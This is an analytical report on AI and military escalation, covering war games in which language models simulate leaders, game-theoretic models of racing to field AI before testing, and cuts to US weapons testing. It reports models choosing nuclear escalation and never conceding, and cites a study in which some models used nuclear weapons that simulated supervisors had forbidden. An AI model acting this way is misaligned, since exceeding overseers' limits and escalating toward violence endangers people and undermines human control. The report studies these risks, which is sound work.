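Teams had read differing descriptions of whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. Neither detail had a detectable effect on their choices, but China's behaviour after the accident did. If real officials respond like these players, a warning about an AI system's error rate may have little influence on how they plan to use it.

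Lamparth and colleagues then gave the same game to three OpenAI language models, which simulated whole teams of players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, both newer models. All three models chose the cautious order to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but the two newer ones also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the players' actions.

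### Models playing national leaders

In other experiments, language models play against each other. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran one of the first for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a nation could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. Another model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

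Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and all of them escalated in some form. The simulated nations tended to build up their arms against each other, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar risks in 12 newer models, including some that simulated supervisors had forbidden to launch a nuclear strike.

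In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London used more capable models and a longer, more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

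In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield. In 76%, a player threatened a nuclear attack on the other's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least that far.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
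| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. After a player threatened or used nuclear weapons, the opponent backed off only 25% of the time.

Time pressure had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and did not anticipate the change. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a model that seems cautious in a test without time pressure may not stay cautious under a deadline.

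The game also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from them. In one, the model had chosen a limited nuclear campaign against military targets, and the game turned it into a full nuclear attack. This resembles the standoff between the destroyer and the frigate, since the other side sees what happened and has to guess whether it was intended.

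### Why the results differ

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected to see the same thing when they ran their own game. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they report that two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute went through several turns of crisis and found ways out of it. Giving one state new tactical nuclear weapons made no difference. When League and Dawson then told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

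League and Dawson suspect that the aims a game sets for its players cause the escalation. Payne's rules give this some support. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A player that tracked the score would learn that escalating usually helped. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models could write any move instead of picking from a list, so they can't say which difference mattered.

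In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear war games, look for the cause of AI models' failure to de-escalate in their training text. According to them, the published literature on nuclear strategy contains many threats and shows of resolve but much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war. Because deterrence depends on it, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They keep their doubts for private meetings, which are missing from the training text.

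The largest test found less escalation than Payne's. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 short scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers, varying the country and the wording. They asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats made up between 8 and 22% of the answers, depending on the model.

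Part of the gap between "less than 2%" and "95%" comes from what the two studies counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

That is still only half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from the format of the contest, in which each side responded to the other's last move and one side had to win.

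Jensen and colleagues also found that answers varied between runs, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer with time to ask only once would see one of those answers and might assume the model gives it consistently. On average, models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

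The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. It also points out that Payne ran all his games in English, as did Jensen and colleagues.

### From a model's move to an army's

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. Unlike a president, who has memories, advisers and a family and has to live with the result, a model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed. Of the experiments above, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in the same game, and it found considerable agreement as well as differences. Payne's paper cites it as showing that models were significantly more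 aggressive, which is a stronger claim than Lamparth and colleagues make.

The games are more useful as evidence about the advice that officers might get. Planning staffs already use language models to draft and criticise plans, so it matters if a model presents a nuclear threat as a routine option or never suggests a concession. But advice affects a decision only as far as people heed it, and none of these studies measured how a model's suggestions change what a commander does. Jensen and colleagues list that as future work. An officer might be less likely to reject a reckless plan when tired and with only two minutes left to decide.

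The games also provide little evidence about the software in a ship's defences or a drone. That software classifies radar tracks and images and doesn't reason in words about credibility and resolve. How it behaves in a standoff depends on its error rates and the rules its owners set, which tests of GPT-5.2 can't show.

### Evidence from current wars

AI has sped up targeting in some wars. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published in September 2026, Ved Shinde writes that the Maven system makes American targeting decisions in the Persian Gulf ten times faster without any loss of judgement, but he gives no error rates to show that judgement hasn't suffered. Errors are harder to catch when each target gets less attention. Maven could process roughly 100 targets a day before it used AI and 5,000 afterwards. If 50 analysts each worked 12 hours a day,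 they could spend six hours on each of 100 targets, but only about seven minutes on each of 5,000.

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although, according to the magazine, the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check every target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the records to check either account.

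In Ukraine, the software is often used mainly to get drones through jamming, not to save time. The Russian strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows what can happen when software picks the final target. But the strike came more than four years into a full-scale invasion, and nothing suggests that it widened the war.

The wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine are poor tests of crisis stability, because the two sides were already fighting when the software came into use. They show that armed forces will accept much shorter reviews when they want more targets, and that civilians may be harmed by the mistakes. They don't show whether the same software would turn a standoff between the United States and China into a war.

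### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Incidents between states that were not at war give some grounds for optimism about escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response but then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper over the Black Sea, which led to the drone's loss, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

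Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran war games in which teams of national security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Teams that had lost a drone chose milder responses than those that had lost a plane with a crew. Without casualties, leaders face less public anger and have more room to let an incident pass.

With no crew at risk, states are also more willing to send drones and to shoot at them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war, and that this makes small conflicts between evenly matched rivals more likely, some of which could grow. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to serious fighting. Drones might cut that chance to 1 in 500, but the yearly risk would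 still rise if there were more than 50 incidents. Lin-Greenberg's games provide evidence about the risk per incident, but we have much less evidence about how many more incidents there would be.

Machines would also have more chances to collide. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about uncrewed ships and aircraft near China. Participants worried that vehicles might collide and that algorithms might cause escalation nobody wanted. They thought the existing rules for avoiding accidents at sea and in the air didn't fit uncrewed vehicles.

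### Better information

AI might prevent some crises by giving officers a more accurate picture. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI can take in more data than people can and process it faster. In the standoff at sea, a better classifier might have recognised the drone within five seconds, leaving A's officer with 55 seconds and no reason to fire. Militaries can use the time a machine saves to give people longer to decide, rather than to fire sooner.

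In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members, under stress and in a gunfight with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. A system that alerted the crew to this mismatch might have saved the airliner.

In 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had minutes to think and permission to disagree with the computer. In practice, an officer with five seconds to override a computer has neither the time to think nor permission to disagree.

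Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that individual technologies usually contribute to failures of deterrence without being the main cause, and that small improvements in capability are rarely decisive. The risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older problems, such as fear of a surprise attack. By that account, automated ships would be most dangerous between rivals who already deeply distrusted each other.

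### Threats that carry themselves out

Some strategists see a possible benefit in giving up control. Shinde retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded the island. In it, the American ships are autonomous and programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. If Soviet leaders knew this, they would realize that the Americans could not back down and that the choice between peace and war was left to them.

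It is hard to prove that a ship's software will fire automatically. The ship looks exactly like one whose captain can still refuse to fire, and an engineer can switch between the two settings in a moment. Moscow might have thought the threat was a bluff and defied it. Even if Moscow had believed the threat, a faulty sensor could still have started the war it was meant to prevent.

Governments have been reluctant to hand their gravest decisions to machines. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. But a war between nuclear powers might begin with a much smaller decision, such as whether to let a frigate's software return fire.

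On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier that the United States would bomb a missile site if this happened. Kennedy chose to wait, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. An automated force that followed the advisers' plan would have bombed the site within minutes.

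## Why a race can reward fielding weapons before testing is finished

Before a crisis, a navy can test how a frigate's software will respond to a stray drone by running the software against recorded and simulated radar tracks. That takes months, and a rival may deploy similar software at sea in the meantime. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces field AI before they finish testing it.

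Each side in a race may test its weapons less than both would prefer if three premises hold. First, testing takes time, especially when the dangerous failures are rare. If software wrongly opens fire in 1 encounter out of 1,000, a trial of 100 encounters has about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong, and testers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Second, a side gains by fielding a system first. Third, part of the harm from an accident falls on others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of cyberweapons that the US government built and criminals then stole and used.

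### A game of testing and rushing

Suppose two navies are developing the same kind of software, and each must either finish its tests or rush. Winning the race is worth 100 points. If there is an accident, such as a mistaken launch that starts a battle, each side loses 60 points. The winner's system has a 5% risk of an accident if the winner finished its tests and 25% if it rushed. If both navies make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance of winning.

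If both test, each expects 50 − 0.05 × 60 = 47. If both rush, each expects 50 − 0.25 × 60 = 35. If only one rushes, the risk of an accident is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%, which lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.21 × 60 = 12.6. The navy that rushed expects 80 − 12.6 = 67.4, and the other expects 20 − 12.6 = 7.4. The table shows one navy's expected payoff, both here and in a second version where rushing wins only 55% of the time.

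| One navy's choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test (rushing wins 80%) | 47 | 7.4 |
| Rush (rushing wins 80%) | 67.4 | 35 |
| Test (rushing wins 55%) | 47 | 35.4 |
| Rush (rushing wins 55%) | 45.4 | 35 |

In the 80% version, each navy does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 35 each, when they could have had 47 each if both had tested. A navy that tests while its rival rushes gives up most of its chance of winning. It lowers the risk of an accident only from 25% to 21%, because the rival's rushed system still usually wins.

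In the 55% version, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The three premises are therefore not enough to favor rushing. The head start from skipping tests must also be large. With these numbers, rushing against a rival that tests is the better choice only if it wins more than about 57% of the time. The prize must be large too. If rushing wins 80% of the time but the prize is worth less than 32, testing is the better reply to a rival that tests.

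A race can reward rushing even when an accident harms only the side that causes it. The worst accident of the missile race hurt only the side that was hurrying. In October 1960, a fully fuelled Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad while crews were working on it, killing dozens of people. If an accident in the game harms only the navy whose system fails, a navy still does better by rushing in the 80% version (68 against 48.5 if its rival tests, 42.5 against 19.4 if its rival rushes). Stafford and colleagues likewise find that their main results hold when accidents harm only the state that causes them. Sharing the harm does increase the two navies' combined loss when both rush, from 12 to 24.

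### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published an early formal model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were considering a race to build the first very powerful AI, but note that the model fits other technologies with a large reward for being first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

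A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

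s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team is completely safe. More rivals and more enmity reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it, because skipping precautions then makes less difference to who wins.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If it were safer than that, the second team could gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at full enmity therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, and at half that enmity a 40% risk. The table shows the chance of disaster before any team's capability is drawn, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2.

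| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that knowing more makes the race more dangerous. The finding depends heavily on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Because luck plays no part, even the smallest lead is enough to win, so a leader that sees a rival just behind drops nearly all its precautions.

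### When luck also decides the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model but limit it to two states and add luck. A state whose net performance is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. With d = 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. The two versions of the navies' game could describe two races with the same head start, one about seven times as decisive as the other.

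Enmity lowers safety in every version of the model. Greater decisiveness usually does too, because each precaution a state skips then raises its chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and skip precautions. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies mainly to races in which chance plays little part.

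In the basic model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. That fits military AI poorly, since both sides will field their systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both states take fewer, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each takes 55% of the precautions it would take in the basic model, except where the maximum level of precautions applies.

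Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They suggest that the atomic bomb project became riskier as success became more certain. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. Later the Americans worked in secret, and they went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test took place in July, so the Americans were no longer racing Germany when they went ahead.

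### The laggard that gambles

Stafford and colleagues add the option of waiting. In their model, two states start at low levels of knowledge about a technology and have a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At any point, a state can field the most powerful version it knows how to build, field a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. Once a state reaches the top level, it can field the technology without risk.

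In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues find that whether this holds depends on enmity and on how good the laggard's technology is. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the laggard assigns a harm of 1 to a disaster and a harm of e, representing enmity, to losing. If it waits, it is certain to lose. If it fields what it has, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from fielding is 0.2 + 0.5e, which is less than e whenever e is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 5% and the chance of disaster is still 20%, e has to be above 0.8.

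A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, while a bitter rival that is somewhat behind may gamble. If that rival catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. When the two states are less hostile, the laggard doesn't gamble until it has drawn level, so a close race is riskier than one with a wider gap. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the prize is large, whether such a deal can prevent a race depends on the gap between the two states.

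The argument that a laggard will gamble depends on the assumption that an inferior system can win outright and end the contest. The other two models also assume a permanent prize. Military AI rarely offers one, since rivals match most advances in language models within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that states building a next-generation fighter jet or tank have little reason to cut corners, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first. Much military AI is more like the jet than the atomic bomb. The exceptions are a war already under way, in which a few months can decide a campaign, and any system that leaders believe would give them a lasting lead.

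### Rivals that can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real rivals can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that can change speed at any moment, while knowledge of how to keep the technology safe advances at a steady rate. The race has no finish line. Each competitor earns more as it moves further ahead, but both risk ruin whenever the leader gets ahead of what is known about safety. Both race when that risk is low, racing cannot last when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between.

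Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a larger lead before the other side responds. Armstrong and colleagues find almost the reverse for rivals who choose only once, because knowing that the other is close tempts each to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's rivals choose repeatedly, so each can make its restraint depend on what it knows the other is doing. Armed forces develop software continually, so repeated choice seems more realistic, although Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that their work might also apply to the United States and China.

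Models differ on whether greater danger brings restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy too early. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, conclude that states would stop racing to superintelligence if they thought losing control of it would be harmful enough. The navies' game shows how danger can have both effects. If the loss from an accident is 200 instead of 60, a navy does better to test when its rival tests (40 against 38) and to rush when its rival rushes (0 against −22). The greater loss turns the game into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the harm is greater still, both states eventually pause whatever the other does.

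People don't necessarily behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a development race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who came first, or tied, would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

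Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would matter. Neither prediction held, but the opponent's last move did predict unsafe choices. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option if both players had just played safe, but this pattern disappeared or slightly reversed among players who had just chosen the unsafe option. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and their participants were online volunteers who risked only their earnings from the game.

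### Unreliable weapons and cautious armed forces

A weapon that doesn't work gives no advantage, so the risk of failure weakens the case for rushing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds this into a model of commercial AI. In the model, others may discover a developer's unsafe methods and refuse its product, in which case it earns nothing. In the navies' game, suppose a rushed system has a 30% chance of failing outright, in which case a rival that tested wins the race. The chance of winning by rushing then falls from 80% to 56%, just below the break-even point, and rushing against that rival is no longer worthwhile.

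The objection holds for failures that appear early and hurt the owner. An army whose drones miss their targets will find out within days. But software can be effective as a weapon and still be dangerous. The frigate's program might shoot down every incoming missile and also return fire at a launch that was never aimed at it. The owner would see it perform well in every exercise and might not discover the mistake until a real crisis. Testers facing a deadline can more easily skip testing thousands of unusual encounters than skip demonstrating that the weapon hits its targets.

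Scharre agrees that armed forces have strong reasons to want dependable equipment, and that military specifications often make it tougher than the commercial version, but he doubts that this is enough. Preparing for war is dangerous, so armed forces neither demand nor expect accident-free operations. In peacetime, they also lack the direct feedback companies get from a market. Slow bureaucracy does not guarantee thorough testing either, because a programme can take decades and still rush one stage, as he says happened with the F-35 fighter.

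### Fixing the software later

A navy can correct software after fielding it, unlike a ship's hull. If an update removes a fault before the fault does any harm, the navy loses little by fielding the system early. But the prospect of updates also makes early fielding more attractive. In the version of the game where rushing wins 55% of the time, both navies test. Suppose updates cut the accident risk of a rushed system from 25% to 15%. Against a rival that tests, rushing now yields 48.7 and testing yields 47. Against a rival that rushes, rushing yields 41 and testing yields 38.7. Both navies therefore rush, and each ends up with 41 instead of 47. The risk of an accident rises from 5% to 15%, although the technology has become safer.

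Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, with low enmity and one state ahead, neither state fields anything yet if the most powerful version it can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both field it immediately. Lowering that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Safety improvements help when states would field the technology anyway, which is more likely between bitter enemies. In the 80% version of the navies' game, both rush with or without updates, so the same updates lower the risk from 25% to 15%.

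Early fielding also produces data that no test range can supply. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues first that using AI in smaller wars speeds up its development and spread, and second that this feeds competition between the great powers and raises the risk of war between them, though it considers one step more secure than the other. If combat data improve the next version, a state that waits to finish testing falls behind in learning as well as in deployment, and the head start from rushing grows.

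How much updates help depends on how much damage a fault does before engineers discover it. They can correct a recogniser that mistakes decoys for tanks after a few wasted drones, but if the first sign of a fault is a missile fired at another country's warship, the correction comes too late. Each update can also introduce new faults. To catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, a navy needs about 3,000 more trials after every change, and it may never complete them if the software changes every few weeks.

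## The record on testing military AI before use

In the navies' game, a side can gain by rushing, but a game is not evidence that armed forces really cut their tests short. Most of the public evidence is American. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's weapons testing and its oversight of AI were both short of staff. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault that fuller testing would have caught.

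### What testers try to find out

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes several kinds of test that American weapons go through. In developmental testing, the contractor and the government look for faults in the design. In operational testing, the government checks whether the weapon is effective in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures what the weapon does to a target and whether the weapon itself survives being hit.

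For the frigate's missile defence, developmental tests might replay recorded radar tracks through the software. In operational tests, an ordinary crew would take the ship to sea and face drones, decoys and broken radio links, because the crew matters as much as the software. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later noted that Patriot crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile would perform very well in almost any trial, but would make about four such mistakes over 41,000 sorties.

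AI testers also need their own data. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a US Navy engineering officer, the Pentagon's manual on testing AI requires the government to use test data independent of the contractor's training data. If every training photograph of an enemy tank shows sand in the background, the network may learn to look for sand, and test photographs from the same collection won't expose the mistake.

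Testers can then use the results to build an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough to field in particular situations. For the frigate, the argument might be that the software won't return fire at a launch aimed at something else, as long as the ship uses a given radar and operates in waters like those in the trials. If the ship got a new radar, testers would have to make the argument again.

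Courtney notes that the US military services have no common standard for how much evidence such a case needs. Each sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. If the Air Force certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

### Why learned software is harder to test than a missile

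Missiles also meet new weather and new countermeasures, but engineers understand a rocket motor well enough to test it in extreme cold and heat and trust it at temperatures in between. They can't reason that way about a trained network, because nobody wrote the rule it follows. The Marines who got past an AI camera without jamming or damaging it hid in cardboard boxes, a disguise it had not learned to recognise.

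Suppose an image recogniser is right 98% of the time in clear conditions and 70% of the time in smoke. Its overall score depends on how many of the test images contain smoke. The enemy can also make the smoky cases harder with new camouflage.

| Situation | Share of targets seen clearly | Accuracy when clear | Accuracy in smoke | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 90% | 98% | 70% | 95% |
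| Battle | 40% | 98% | 70% | 81% |
| Same battle, new camouflage | 40% | 98% | 50% | 69% |

The recogniser that scored 95% on the range now gets nearly a third of its targets wrong, although nobody has changed its software.

Engineers can retrain an image-recognition network on pictures of new camouflage, but that changes weights the network also uses to recognise everything else, so testers have to rerun the old tests too. If a new version arrives every 30 days, testers must run 100 encounters a day to reach the 3,000 needed to catch a rare failure. That is too many for a real ship but easy for a simulator, though a simulator contains only the situations its programmers thought of.

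Language models add another difficulty because the armed forces often don't know how the supplier built them. In the survey behind GAO's October 2026 report, the Air Force complained that companies weren't transparent about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on can't be sure that the data didn't include their test questions.

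### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, also sets a limit of 30 days. Hegseth orders the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within that time of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", a term AI researchers use for how closely a system's behaviour or aims match what its makers intended.

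Under the heading of a "wartime approach to blockers", Hegseth tells the department to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", and the list continues with network approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He seems to count testing requirements among the obstacles, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but the grammar is ambiguous and he could mean that the department should remove whatever slows its testers down.

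He also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The board can't waive the testing rules that Congress has put into law, such as the one requiring the Pentagon's independent test office to approve plans for the operational testing of major weapons programmes. But the requirement for independent test data comes from the department's own manual on testing AI, so the board could presumably waive it, though the strategy doesn't say that it should.

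The department will still test AI under the strategy, though partly by using it. Hegseth wants the AI office to give operators new tools, collect their feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of his seven priority projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation, which could also help testers. The AI office must report monthly on how quickly the priority projects deploy their products and must measure their effect on missions, but the strategy doesn't require a monthly figure for errors.

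Congress, by contrast, passed a defence authorisation act in December 2025 that requires the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and write testing procedures and performance standards for them. Courtney objects that the officers who buy AI have to satisfy both the act and the strategy, with no instructions in either on how to do so.

The 30-day limit also conflicts with network security rules. Officials must grant software an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. According to Courtney, this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services, and the Army needs a separate approval for equipment in the field. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and approval takes four, the troops always get a model two releases old. The department can meet its target by speeding up approvals or by checking less, and counting the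 days since release wouldn't distinguish between the two.

### The cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the test office protected by law. The services run most tests themselves, while DOT&E reviews their plans, observes the tests and gives Congress its own assessment of the results. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly.

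In May 2025 Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week and promised savings of more than $300 million a year (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Reports of its previous size range from 82 civilians to 126, largely because they count different things.

| What the source counted | Before the order | Level Hegseth set | January 2026 |
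|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | Not given | Not given |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian and military staff together | 94 | 45 | Not given |

The figure of 126 covers posts the office could fill. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of them were occupied. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) attributes the figure of 94 to a defence official who spoke at the time of the order and counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. That leaves 24 occupied civilian posts unexplained. Some of the people in those posts may have been on loan from the services, since Hegseth's order sent such staff back.

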